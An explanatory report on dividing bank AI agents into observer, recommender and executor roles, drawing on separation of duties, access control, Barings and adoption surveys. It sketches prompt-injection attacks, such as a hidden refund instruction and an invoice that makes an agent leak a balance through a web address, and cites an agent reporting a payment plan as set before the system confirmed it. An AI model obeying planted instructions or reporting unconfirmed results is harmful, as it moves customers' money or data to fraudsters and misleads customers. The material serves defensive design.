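# Observer, Recommender and Executor Roles for AI Agents in Banks

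## AI agents in banks and the controls banks already had

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to work towards a goal in several steps. Banks use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. To limit what a faulty agent can do, many banks give their agents different powers. An observer only reads and reports, a recommender prepares actions for a person to approve, and an executor acts by itself within fixed limits. The idea behind these roles is much older than AI agents, as banks have long had to find ways to let people handle money without trusting any one of them completely.

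Financial firms already commonly use agents, though the extent is hard to measure. In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey cited by Reuters, 52% of financial firms reported using agents, 29% in pilots and 23% at a later stage, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). These figures need some caution because firms use the word "agent" loosely. Some companies apply it to advice chatbots and assistants that cannot take any action for the user, according to *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025).

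### One task, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to complain that the bank charged the March account fee twice. The bank has set up an agent to resolve fee complaints and given it three tools, which are functions the agent can call. One lists the transactions on an account, one posts a refund and one sends the customer a message.

The model reads the complaint and a description of each tool. It then writes a short text with the name of the transaction tool, the account number and the month. Software around the model recognises this text as a tool call, runs the function on the bank's systems and adds the result to the model's input. The result shows two fees of £12 on the same day. The model could post a refund, message the customer for details or pass the case to staff. It calls the transaction tool again, for April, to check whether anyone has already returned the money. It finds no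 refund, so it calls the refund tool for £12, reads the confirmation, sends the customer a message and stops.

The model chose each step in that sequence based on the previous result, rather than following steps written by a programmer. This lets an agent handle an oddly worded complaint, but it also means the agent can take a path that nobody at the bank foresaw. Older banking models do much less. According to Quick and colleagues, a fraud-screening model produces a score or a yes-or-no answer, and the same inputs produce the same output each time. Language models sample their output from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce different answers. Partly for that reason, many financial firms first used them as "copilots", which draft text or code and leave the final action to an employee.

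An AI agent with a refund tool can act without an employee checking its output first. A language model only produces text, so when a copilot drafts a letter with the wrong sum in it, the person who reads the draft can correct it in a minute or two. When the model can use the refund tool, the same mistake becomes an entry in the bank's books. The bank then has to notice the error, trace it and recover money that the customer may already have spent. In the meantime, other systems will have used the false entry for statements and reports. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, lists "unauthorized or erroneous actions" and "disruption to connected systems" among the dangers of highly autonomous agents, in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

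Outsiders can also deliberately make an agent take the wrong action. In prompt injection, they plant text in something the agent reads, and the agent obeys it as if it were an instruction. For example, a fraudster could end a fee complaint with an instruction to refund £900 to another account, written in white on a white background.

### The older controls

Banks long ago designed their procedures to guard against clerks who can move money making mistakes, stealing or being tricked. The best known of these procedures is separation of duties, or maker-checker, which requires that no one person or program both prepares and approves the same transaction. A thief then needs an accomplice, and a second person or program has a chance to catch honest mistakes. The rule began in paper procedures, and when Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, proposed a way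 for software to enforce it, he stressed how closely his mechanism resembled the earlier manual controls.

Banks refine the rule with approval limits that rise with seniority. A junior employee may release small payments, a manager larger ones, and the largest need more than one signature. Bankers call approval by two people a "four eyes" check and approval by three a "six eyes" check. American Banker's *Digital workers are coming. Managing them is a new challenge* lists high-value payments, sanctions screening and the entry of standard settlement instructions (the stored details of where a client's money should go) as typical uses of these checks. The limits cap what one person can lose in a single transaction and reserve senior staff's time for larger sums.

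Least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions its task needs. Computer scientists had made it a design principle by the mid-1970s, to limit accidents as much as crime. A program that cannot touch a record cannot corrupt it by mistake, and investigators have fewer programs to examine after an incident. In the fee complaint, if the refund tool can only reverse a fee on the account that paid it, the fraudster's hidden instruction about £900 cannot be carried out, even if the model obeys it.

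Much of early computer security came from the armed forces, which worried mainly about who could read a secret. Banks worry at least as much about who can change a record. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney drew this contrast in a 1987 paper comparing military and commercial security policy. A workshop met that October to respond to the paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. In Clark and Wilson's scheme, users can change important data only by running approved programs, and the computer keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data.

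Ferraiolo and Kuhn, two researchers at the US standards agency NIST, generalised the scheme a few years later into role-based access control. The administrator gives permissions to a role, such as teller, loan officer or accountant, and then assigns people to the role. Each role permits a set of transactions, and each transaction is a program tied to particular data. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) uses a banking example to show why permissions have to be set by transaction. A teller who records a deposit and an accounting supervisor who corrects one need the same read and write access to the same files. They differ only in the program they run and what it writes to the log, so file permissions alone could not separate the two jobs.

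Three rules define the model. A user can execute a transaction only while acting in some role; the role must be one for which the user has authorisation; and the transaction must be on the list for that role. In the paper's notation the last rule reads

exec(s, t) ⇒ t ∈ TA(AR(s))

where s is the user, t the transaction, AR(s) the role the user is currently acting in, and TA the set of transactions which that role allows. The arrow runs one way only. If a user executes a transaction, the transaction must be on the list, but its presence on the list does not guarantee that the user may execute it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn left this room deliberately, so that a trainee supervisor could hold the supervisor's role with some of its powers held back. An agent's tools are very close to transactions in this sense, and a bank can treat an agent in the same way, with a list of tools and then further limits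 on how the agent may use them.

The same paper distinguishes two ways of separating duties. Under a static rule, nobody who can initiate payments may hold the role that authorises them. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought this could be too rigid for business and could cost more than the fraud it prevented. A dynamic rule lets one person hold both roles but stops them from authorising a payment they initiated. The computer must then check the user's identity as well as their role, which is awkward when the users are copies of one program.

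### Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 because of one employee's trading in Singapore. Nick Leeson had joined Barings Futures Singapore in 1992 as general manager and head trader. He had authority to trade only on small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka futures exchanges, which his superiors considered almost risk-free, but he was making large one-way bets on Japanese shares and government bonds.

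At most banks, a trader could not hide such bets for long, because a separate department, the back office, processes the paperwork for each trade. Leeson also ran the back office in Singapore. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), summarizing the official inquiry, explains that this let him change the number and details of his trades afterward and hide the losses in secret accounts. In 1994 Barings' internal auditors recommended that a trader should not run the back office, but management did not act on the advice.

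When Kenneth Clarke, the British finance minister, presented the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) to Parliament, he put the cumulative loss at more than £20 million at the end of 1993, more than £200 million a year later and £827 million after the collapse (Hansard, 1995). The cost of closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million, against group capital of about £350 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia observed that the bank might have survived if someone had discovered the loss at the end of 1994. A separate back office could have exposed Leeson's bad bets while the bank could still pay for them, though it would not have prevented him from placing them.

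The missing separation of duties was only one cause of the disaster. London sent Singapore the money to cover the losses without independently checking the requests, and by the end this funding came to twice the group's capital. Managers believed that they were lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral, and did not ask why. Throughout 1994, nobody accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities. The auditor in Singapore had described the controls there as satisfactory. Several people could have caught Leeson without any change to his job, so the inquiry's lessons for management included clear responsibility for each business and quick action on audit findings, as well as segregation of duties.

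### Where an agent differs from an employee and from ordinary software

Job descriptions and access lists transfer well enough to AI agents, but they rest on assumptions about the worker that an agent does not meet. The FSB therefore seems right to have moved away from comparing agents to employees. Its draft guidance of June 2026 suggested that firms could adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version, in October, dropped the phrase and warned that agents "do not reason like humans", as CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports. Some in the industry also make the comparison. Peter Piatetsky, whose company Castellum.ai sells agents that investigate money-laundering alerts, told American Banker that his firm treats an agent much as a manager would treat a human employee.

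One of these assumptions is that errors build up at human speed. Leeson took more than two years to ruin Barings. If nobody checks the accounts for four hours, an agent that posts one wrong refund every ten seconds will have posted 1,440. A review the next morning, which is reasonable for a clerk's work, would come far too late. Conventional software can also do damage quickly, as the trading firm Knight Capital's losses in 2012 showed.

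Quick and colleagues describe systems in which hundreds or thousands of agents work together, and a bank can add another copy of an agent far more easily than it can hire a clerk. Clerks tend to make different mistakes, but copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to share a weakness and to show it at about the same time. Maker-checker works because the checker probably will not repeat the maker's error, which is doubtful if both are agents running on the same model. A dynamic rule of the kind Ferraiolo and Kuhn described would still allow the payment, because the two agents have different user identities. American Banker mentions a bank that was considering agents for its four-eyes checks, where they would give feedback on work that people had completed. That is more promising, since a person and a model are less likely to make the same mistake.

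A bank can test conventional software and expect it to keep behaving as it did in the test. An agent may take different steps in response to the same complaint from one day to the next. Its behaviour can also change when the bank connects a new tool or rewrites its instructions, and Quick and colleagues warn that testing each component in isolation may not show how several agents will behave together. A test therefore shows only a sample of the agent's behaviour, and that sample becomes less representative over time.

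Prompt injection has no good parallel among either employees or ordinary programs. Fraudsters deceive clerks every day, but a clerk knows that a customer's letter is not an order from the manager. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model has no such boundary between instructions and data. In SQL injection, an older attack, a criminal types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably defeat it because a database distinguishes commands from data, and they can force it to keep the two apart. A model receives a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make prompt injection harder by training the model to favour the bank's instructions or by marking the customer's words as data, but David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever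 rule it out.

The evidence so far supports him. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack agents with hidden instructions. Some attempts succeeded against each of the 13 models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The contestants could see the agent's whole conversation, which a stranger writing to a bank cannot, so these rates may well overstate a stranger's chance of success. But a fraudster can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

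David C advises assuming that some attacks will succeed and designing systems to limit the damage. An attacker who controls the model can do whatever its tools can do, so the bank should ask what would happen if it gave the attacker those tools directly. He passes on the rule that while a model is processing text from an outside party, its permissions should drop to those of that party. An agent that reads letters from strangers would then have no more power over the bank's accounts than a stranger has.

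## The three roles and the rights each one holds

An observer can only report on what it reads. A recommender makes proposals, which take effect only if a person approves them. Only an executor has execution rights, the permissions that let an agent change something in the bank's systems or move money. Banks and their advisers draw much the same division under several other names.

An agent's role depends on the permissions the bank grants it, so one model can fill all three roles. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) gives the example of a credit agent. While the agent only summarises an applicant's file, a human reviewer makes the lending decision. Once the bank authorises it to refuse the loan, the bank must be able to explain that refusal later, even if the model is the same.

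A bank that applied the three roles strictly would grant these rights:

| | Observer | Recommender | Executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Records its task needs | Records it needs to prepare a proposal | Records it needs to carry out and confirm its listed actions |
| Draft | Reports and alerts | Proposed actions, with reasons | Actions on its list |
| Submit | Reports, to staff or a case queue | Proposals, to a person who can approve them | Listed actions, straight to the bank's systems; anything else goes to a person |
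| Approve | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing; managers approve the list and limits in advance |
| Change | Nothing | Nothing except its own drafts | Only the records its list names |
| Send | Nothing outside the bank | Nothing outside the bank until a person approves it | Only the messages and payments on its list |
| Credentials | Its own, read-only | Its own, for reading and filing proposals; the approver uses a personal login | Its own, valid only for its listed tools |
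| Who answers for it | The manager of the process | The approver for each action, the manager of the process for the agent | The manager who granted the list and limits |

No agent in the table can approve anything, because letting one agent approve another's proposals would undo the separation of duties.

The observer must be able to write reports to a queue or a mailbox so that somebody sees what it finds. "Change nothing" can therefore only refer to accounts, customer records and the like. The bank also has to check what happens to those reports. If its software blocks a card automatically whenever the observer raises an alert, the observer is in effect blocking cards.

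Messages to customers count as actions too. *The Agent is the Easy Part* (Tang, Grimond and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the consultancy BCG and the Thai banking group SCBX, describes an agent that tells a customer "your payment plan is set" before the bank's core system has accepted the plan. If the system then rejects it, for example because of an out-of-date balance, the customer is already relying on a promise the bank has not made. The paper's rule is that the agent never reports a result without a receipt from the system.

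### Credentials and responsibility

If an agent logs in as the clerk whose work it does, it can open the right systems, but it also holds every right the clerk holds, including many its task does not need. The log would also show the clerk's name against both the agent's proposal and the clerk's own approval, so an auditor could not tell whether a second party had looked at the transaction.

Tang and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own identity and short-lived tokens. A token is a digital pass that the agent presents with each request, tying the request to that agent, the user it is acting for, a set of rights and a single session. A thief who copies a token can use it only briefly and with few rights. Tokens do not limit how often the agent uses its rights, so the bank must limit the rate of calls separately.

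A bank cannot discipline an agent, so a person has to answer for what it does. Tang and colleagues want exactly one accountable owner for each kind of decision, but they let software be the owner. Credit decisions, for example, belong to scoring models and policy, and ordinary code decides whether an agent may write to a record. This is a sensible way to settle which component makes a decision, but a scoring model cannot answer for a bad loan either, so the bank still needs a named person behind each component. Lee Wan Sie, who leads work on AI governance at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, takes this view in The Asian Banker's *How much authority should banks give AI agents?*. She adds that the bank remains responsible when it buys the agent's components from other companies.

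Financial firms and AI vendors are less settled than regulators on who is responsible for AI. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated firm, but only 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors did. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide case by case. This preference is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table, since a bank has to know who will answer for an agent before granting it any rights.

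### A payment-exceptions desk

Suppose a bank runs a payment-exceptions desk, where staff sort out payments that fail, go out twice or do not match the bank's records. The desk has three agents. An observer spots mismatches, a recommender drafts corrections and an executor issues refunds.

A customer sends £480 to a roofer and pays a £15 fee for a same-day transfer. Two of the bank's systems briefly lose their connection, the software retries, and the payment and fee both go through twice. The observer compares the day's payment instructions with the ledger and finds two payments for one instruction. Its credentials let it read both sets of records and add a case to the desk's queue, but not alter the ledger or write to the customer.

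The recommender drafts a request asking the roofer's bank to return the second £480, and a ledger entry that shows the sum as outstanding. Neither takes effect until a member of staff has checked it against the records, found it correct and released it under their own login.

Meanwhile, the executor refunds the second fee, £15, without asking anyone. Its only tool refunds a fee to the account that paid it, with limits on the size and number of refunds. It could not send back the £480 even if the observer's report contained an instruction to do so, because that sum is not a fee. The head of the desk is accountable for all three agents, and the member of staff is accountable for the decision to approve the correction.

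### Choosing a role for each task

To choose a role for a task, a bank has to weigh how much it could lose, whether it can undo the action, how the action affects the customer and what the law requires. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, gives a similar list in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* in The Business Times, but includes uncertainty instead of legal duties.

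The possible loss depends on how often the agent acts as well as on the size of each payment. An unchecked agent could post 1,440 wrong refunds in four hours, which at £15 each would cost the bank £21,600. Lee notes that if a bank requires a person's approval only above a certain sum, many smaller transactions can still add up to a serious exposure. The bank should therefore also watch volumes and patterns over time.

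Whether the bank can undo an action often depends on where the money has gone. It can reverse a fee refund by debiting the same account again, at least until the customer spends the money, but it can only ask for £480 back from a roofer's account at another bank. This difference is the main reason for giving the refund to an executor and the correction to a recommender.

Tang and colleagues would probably be stricter about the refund. They rank actions by how much damage they could do and how hard they are to reverse. Reading a record ranks lowest, followed by drafting a message, contacting a customer, changing a repayment plan and moving money. They let reversible actions with low stakes run unattended from the first day, but require a person's approval at first for irreversible ones that affect customers. The refund moves money, so it ranks highest, but the sum is small and the money can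 only go back to the account it came from. A cautious bank might still have a person approve refunds for the first few months.

Some harm to customers never appears in the bank's accounts. Freezing a card by mistake costs the bank almost nothing, and staff can lift the freeze in a minute, but the customer may be abroad with no other way to pay. Pan thinks suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty may warrant human judgement, while an agent that assembles documents within tight permissions may not need it.

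Legal duties can matter even when the sums are small. A bank that declines a loan must explain why, and Han shows how easily it can lose the ability to do so. In an experiment on credit data from the scoring company FICO, a routine update of the model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, which was enough to cross the threshold for approval. An auditor with only the updated model could not reproduce the original refusal. Han calls the shortfall the Verifiability Gap and defines it, in simplified notation, as

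G = max(0, ρ(A) − V)

where A is the authority the bank has delegated, ρ(A) is the verification which that authority demands, and V is the verification that the bank's saved evidence can supply. A bank can close the gap by keeping better records, which raises V, or by giving the agent a weaker role, which lowers ρ(A). There is no obvious unit for either term, so the formula is more useful for comparing two roles than for calculating anything.

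These four considerations can conflict. Refusing a £200 overdraft puts little money at risk, and the bank can reverse the decision the next day, but it still has to explain the refusal. If the bank averaged its scores on the four considerations, the task would look suitable for an executor. It is safer to follow the strictest consideration. Tang and colleagues similarly say that a bank should judge an agent by its worst outcome rather than its average one.

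The chance of stopping a mistake also matters. *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (Cao, 2026) advises banks to establish who can intervene, the limits of delegation and the consequences of errors. A refund agent is riskier on a Sunday, when nobody is on duty to stop it, than on a Tuesday morning.

Some tasks do not suit any of the three roles. Tang and colleagues advise writing ordinary code for any task whose logic could fit in a flowchart. At the payment desk, a simple program can find two identical payments, and the observer is useful only when names are misspelt or references do not match. Tang and colleagues would also send hardship cases, disputes and irreversible movements of money to a person by design. Lee expects some institutions not to use agents at all for tasks that demand a high degree of certainty.

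Cost, however, gives banks a reason to prefer executors that is unrelated to how safe the task is. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight accounted for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent, while the model's processing accounted for 20% to 25%. Costs will differ for other work.

### Other ways of dividing the powers

Several published scales cover the same ground. Han has four levels, which are assist, recommend, act with approval and act autonomously. EY's has five, which the Greek news site Newsbeast reports from an analysis by two of the firm's specialists, Ajay Rawal and Kostis Chlouverakis. The Cambridge Centre used four levels to classify AI vendors' products. They match the three roles roughly as follows:

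| Role | Han | EY | Cambridge Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Assist | Assistant that summarises | No equivalent |
| Recommender | Recommend; act with approval | Assistant that suggests or drafts; system that does low-risk tasks with approval | AI recommends and a person decides; AI acts and a person approves |
| Executor | Act autonomously, if the bank sets limits | Agent that acts within preset limits | AI acts and a person can intervene |
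| None of the three | Act autonomously without limits | System that coordinates several agents; fully autonomous important decisions | Fully autonomous |

Han applies the four levels to five kinds of financial work: wealth management, compliance, credit, trading, and settlement between agents. In credit, the agent first retrieves data, then recommends terms, then issues terms that a person has approved, and finally approves, denies or prices the loan by itself. In anti-money-laundering work, it first retrieves evidence, then recommends what to do about an alert, then closes or escalates the alert with approval, and finally monitors and acts alone.

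Both of Han's middle levels count as recommenders here, but the difference between them matters for security. An agent that only recommends loan terms has no tool for issuing them, while an agent that acts with approval may have the tool and wait for permission to use it. If the second agent mistakes another message for an approval, it issues the terms without permission. Having separate software issue the terms after a person approves them is nearly as convenient and less risky.

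The entry for money laundering also combines two actions that deserve different rights, escalating alerts and closing them. An agent that escalates an alert wrongly wastes a little of a reviewer's time, but if it closes one wrongly, perhaps nobody will look at that customer again for months. A bank could reasonably let an agent escalate alerts by itself but require approval to close them.

EY's scale has five levels: assistants, systems that carry out low-risk tasks with approval, agents that act within preset limits, systems that coordinate several agents and banking applications, and fully autonomous decision-making on important matters. The last level remains rare and sensitive with regulators. The fourth fits poorly on the scale because coordination concerns the number of agents rather than their power. For example, a system that coordinates ten observers can do less damage than a single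 agent that can make payments.

Tang and colleagues write that a bank must know what an agent may "see, say, recommend, trigger, or execute", and under what conditions. This list is closer to the table of rights than to a ladder, and it treats speaking to customers as a separate power. The three roles have no natural place for an agent that talks to customers but cannot alter an account. In the debt-collection system that Tang and colleagues describe, the agent chooses its own words when negotiating, but it can only offer payment plans from a small set that the bank has already approved. In effect, it has an executor's right limited to making those offers.

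The ladders mostly describe how much a person takes part in the work, whereas the roles describe what the agent could do if it went wrong. An agent might be an assistant on Han's scale because staff only ask it for summaries, yet have a login that can pay invoices. Prompt injection could then make it pay a fraudster's invoice. A bank that wants to know how much money an agent could lose therefore has to look at the agent's permissions as well as its job description.

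Some firms outside traditional banking already divide rights in this way for customers' agents. According to *Banking’s Next Interface Isn’t an App. It’s an A.I. Agent* (Observer, 2026), an article from the digital-asset bank Sygnum, the brokerage Robinhood lets an agent read the whole portfolio but trade only with money set aside for it. The payments company Stripe lets an agent request a payment that a person then approves. The article calls this pattern "read broadly, act narrowly". Limiting what an agent can do is sound, but broad read access fits poorly with least privilege, since an agent with access to every record can leak far more than an agent with access to one account.

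### How common each degree of autonomy is

Most surveys count the firms that use agents but don't show what those agents may do. The most recent, by FT Longitude and the technology companies SAS and Microsoft, covered 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (October 2026) reports that 41% of them said they used agentic AI, and 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031.

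The Cambridge Centre's survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026. Its widely quoted figure of 52% covers 352 financial firms, but more than half of them are fintechs, so the traditional institutions in the survey are a better guide to banks. Of the 140 that answered the question about agents, 32 (23%) had deployed them and 34 (24%) were running pilots. An EY survey for 2025, which Newsbeast cites without a sample size, found that 52% of banks had piloted agents and 16% had fully deployed them. Around the end of 2025, roughly one traditional institution in five seems to have had agents in regular use, and perhaps as many again were trying them out.

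Even this rough estimate is open to some doubt. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise taking claims of adoption "with a pinch of salt" because the industry has no clear definition. The Cambridge Centre defined agentic AI as systems that pursue objectives through autonomous, multi-step sequences of actions, which covers both an agent that only searches the bank's files and writes a summary and one that pays invoices. Firms also volunteered for the survey and assessed themselves, and the Centre warns that those more engaged in AI may have been more likely to respond. SAS and Microsoft both sell AI systems to banks, so their survey also calls for some caution.

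There is less evidence on what agents may do without approval. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which Newsbeast also cites, only 2% of AI use cases involved fully autonomous decisions. That figure covers every kind of AI and dates from before most banks had tried agents. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA survey* (2026), published in March, reports that the American Bankers Association found similar caution, with banks favouring uses that support human judgement, such as document review and compliance testing, over autonomous decisions.

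The Cambridge Centre's figures for vendors are very different. It classified 143 AI vendors by the most autonomous product each one offered. For 21%, the AI only recommended and a person decided. Another 29% offered AI that acts after a person approves, 26% AI that acts while a person can intervene, and 24% full autonomy. Half of the vendors sold a product that could act without prior approval. The share was 60% among vendors that specialise in finance, compared with 44% for general-purpose products. The Centre suggests that specialists build in enough rules and risk thresholds for customers to trust the products with more autonomy on narrow, repetitive tasks.

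Both sets of figures can be right, because the vendor figures show the most that a product can do, and a bank may buy an autonomous product and still have staff approve every action. The Sygnum article lists what agents inside banks do today, including checking customers' identities, screening news reports, monitoring transactions and recommending next steps. Nearly all of these are tasks for observers and recommenders. Most bank agents probably have no execution rights and a minority probably act within limits, but none of these surveys measured permissions directly.

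Banks may not have a full count of their AI agents. In the FT Longitude survey, 92% of respondents said their institution had at least one large language model that staff had developed or were running outside its formal governance. A bank is unlikely to have assigned a role to an agent built on such a model.

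## Observers, which can read but change nothing

An observer never needs to change the bank's records, so the bank can enforce read-only access in the systems that hold the data. Telling the model not to change anything is not enough, because text planted in a document can override that instruction.

### Making access read-only

The main safeguard is a separate login, which the bank's database administrator creates for the agent. The login lets the agent read certain tables but not add, alter or delete anything in them. If the model writes a command that would change a balance, the database rejects it.

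The bank also has to check the login behind each tool. A tool called "get balance" may connect to the ledger through an older login that can also post entries. Ready-made connectors need the same check. Charles Schwab, a US broker, plans to let customers' AI models look up balances through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside tools and data. The protocol does not make a connection read-only, as IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out, so Schwab has to block changes through the permissions it sets.

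A bank can also give the observer a copy of the data instead of access to the live system. A stray command then damages only the copy, even if the permissions are wrong, and a slow search does not hold up payments. But an overnight copy cannot show whether a payment left ten minutes ago, and each copy is another store of customer data that the bank must protect.

Neither measure limits how much the agent can see. If its login covers every account, anyone who hijacks the agent can read every account. The bank can instead issue a token that gives access only to the case in hand. At the payment-exceptions desk, a token for the roofer's duplicate payment would cover that customer's account and that day's instructions, and expire when staff close the case. Such tokens do not work for monitoring, which depends on comparing many customers, but ordinary software can read everything and pass the model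 only the cases that look odd.

Masking replaces names and account numbers with codes, which the bank's own software turns back into names when staff open the report. It protects customers less than it appears to, because a salary, a rent payment and a school fee may together be enough to identify someone.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singapore bank OCBC combines several of these measures in a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on stolen money. A conventional classifier uses 280 facts about each customer to estimate the probability that the customer is a mule. A language model then receives the score and the ten facts that influenced it most, and writes an explanation for the analyst. The prompt described in the paper has no place for a name or an account number, and the model runs on OCBC's own hardware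 so that the data never leave the bank. The language model calls no tools, so it is not an agent, but a bank could supply an observer with data in the same way.

### What observers do, and how well

OCBC has published results from live use. Under its older system of fixed rules, analysts confirmed 61% of the alerts they reviewed as real mules. With the new system they confirmed 89%, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. If analysts reviewed every alert, confirmed cases roughly doubled, from about 129 to about 269 a month. The bank estimates a smaller gain of 60% more detections than its existing reviews produced, perhaps because those reviews would have found some of the same accounts. These gains come from the classifier. Analysts said the language model's explanations made alerts easier to work through, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the explanations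 improved their decisions.

Banks also have to search the news for signs that a client is involved in crime. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes a system for this built at the University of Luxembourg. The system searches the web for a name and takes the top ten results. For each page, a language model scores from 0 to 1 how likely the page is to describe a person of that name, how negative the description is and how risky the activity is. The model then gives the person an overall score. Across three models, the average score was 0.015 to 0.029 for prominent computer scientists and 0.73 to 0.86 for people under US sanctions.

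These are the easy cases, because a search for a sanctioned person will often find the sanction itself. People on regulators' watchlists, who have received warnings, fines or bans, had average scores of only 0.17 to 0.18, so a bank that raised an alert at 0.5 would have raised none for most of them, though some may have deserved a low score. The identity question also covers only the name, so a page about a criminal with the same name as the client would pass.

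Other uses have no published accuracy figures. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* reports that BNY, a US bank, has an agent that validates payment instructions, and that the bank denies its agents broad access to company information. InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (2026) reports that large US banks use agents to vet new clients. In The Business Times' *The rise of the ‘digital colleague’?*, Chris Robinson of the financial services firm IQ-EQ stresses that a tool which extracts information from documents carries very different risks from an agent that makes recommendations. The extraction tool does have less power, but if it misreads an applicant's income, the loan decision can still be wrong.

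### Missed alerts and false reports

An observer raises no alert when it misses something, so the bank may assume that nothing is wrong. OCBC's classifier scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts can investigate about 100 of them, or at most one in 200. The 89% figure covers only the alerts that analysts reviewed, so it does not show how many mules scored too low to raise an alert. The classifier was also trained on people the police or the bank's investigators had already identified, so it may do worse on a new kind of mule.

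A bank can look for misses by having staff check a random sample of the cases that raised no alert, but the sample has to be large. If one unflagged customer in 1,000 is a mule, a sample of 100 will contain none about 90% of the time.

An observer can also find evidence and leave it out of its report. *AMLBench* (2026), a test in which AI agents trace funds from 24 real incidents on blockchains, counts the relevant transfers an agent retrieves separately from those it includes in its final answer. A bank could use its logs to make the same distinction. If the agent never looked up a suspicious payment, it needs better search tools or instructions, but if it looked up the payment and did not mention it, the problem is in how it judges or reports what it finds.

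An observer changes nothing itself, but its false reports can cause harm when people rely on them. If the news screener confuses a client with a criminal of the same name, an employee may close the client's account. One remedy is to make reports easy to check. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a language model that sorts money-laundering alerts must cite the evidence for each recommendation and name the missing evidence that would change it. Investigators can check each citation, but they will still have trouble noticing evidence the model never retrieved.

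### How an agent that only reads can leak data

Suppose an observer checks suppliers' invoices. It can read account records, and it can open web pages to confirm that a supplier exists. A fraudster sends an invoice with a line of tiny type telling the agent to look up a certain customer's balance, add it to the end of a web address and open that page. The agent obeys, and the fraudster's server records the address, including the balance. The agent used only tools for reading and changed none of the bank's records.

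Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025) that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. He points out that loading an image or offering a link for someone to click can also send data out. An observer that only writes reports for staff could therefore leak data if an employee's screen automatically loads an image from an address the agent chose.

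Removing any one of the three stops the attack. Banks can rarely do without outside text, because letters, invoices and payment references all come from strangers. The outward channel is usually the easiest to remove. The bank can cut the agent off from the internet and display its reports as plain text, without images or live links. According to Willison, Microsoft and other software companies whose products leaked data this way mostly fixed the problem by closing the channel. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers that rate a failing grade in web security.

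A news screener has to use the web, so the bank should limit the private data it can see. The screener needs the client's name and perhaps a date of birth, but not the account. In the Luxembourg system, ordinary software runs the search and fetches the pages, and the model only answers questions about them. An instruction planted in a page could not send the model to another address, though it might still cause the model to give a low score. If a second agent holds the client's file, the bank should pass that agent only the score, because the screener's written explanation could include the planted instruction.

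### The October 2026 restrictions on customers' agents

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases. Some customers had begun giving such agents their bank passwords. Over the following weeks several large US institutions tried to hold customers' agents to the observer's role. The National Law Review and The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* give their positions:

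| Institution | Date | Position on outside agents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | Blocks agents that log in with a customer's credentials | Reading balances through connectors such as Plaid; no payments |
| Bank of America | 14 October | Limits access to deposits while it works out who is liable; wants a person to approve money leaving an account | Reading balances through authorised connectors |
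| Charles Schwab | Mid-October | Blocks unauthorised agents | Planned connections for balances and research; no transfers |
| Citigroup | 16 October | Bars agents from logging in or making transactions | Limited read-only access through certain providers |
| Wells Fargo | Terms effective 24 November | No outright block, but the customer bears the risk | Use of an agent at the customer's own risk |

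Plaid and similar companies pass account data to apps with the customer's consent, an arrangement known as open banking. Chase, JPMorgan's retail bank, now lets customers who connect an account choose to share data for six months, a year or "always", according to Empower's *Chase Consent Duration Changes*. The legal basis for these arrangements is unsettled because a court has blocked enforcement of the 2024 federal open-banking rule and the regulator is rewriting it.

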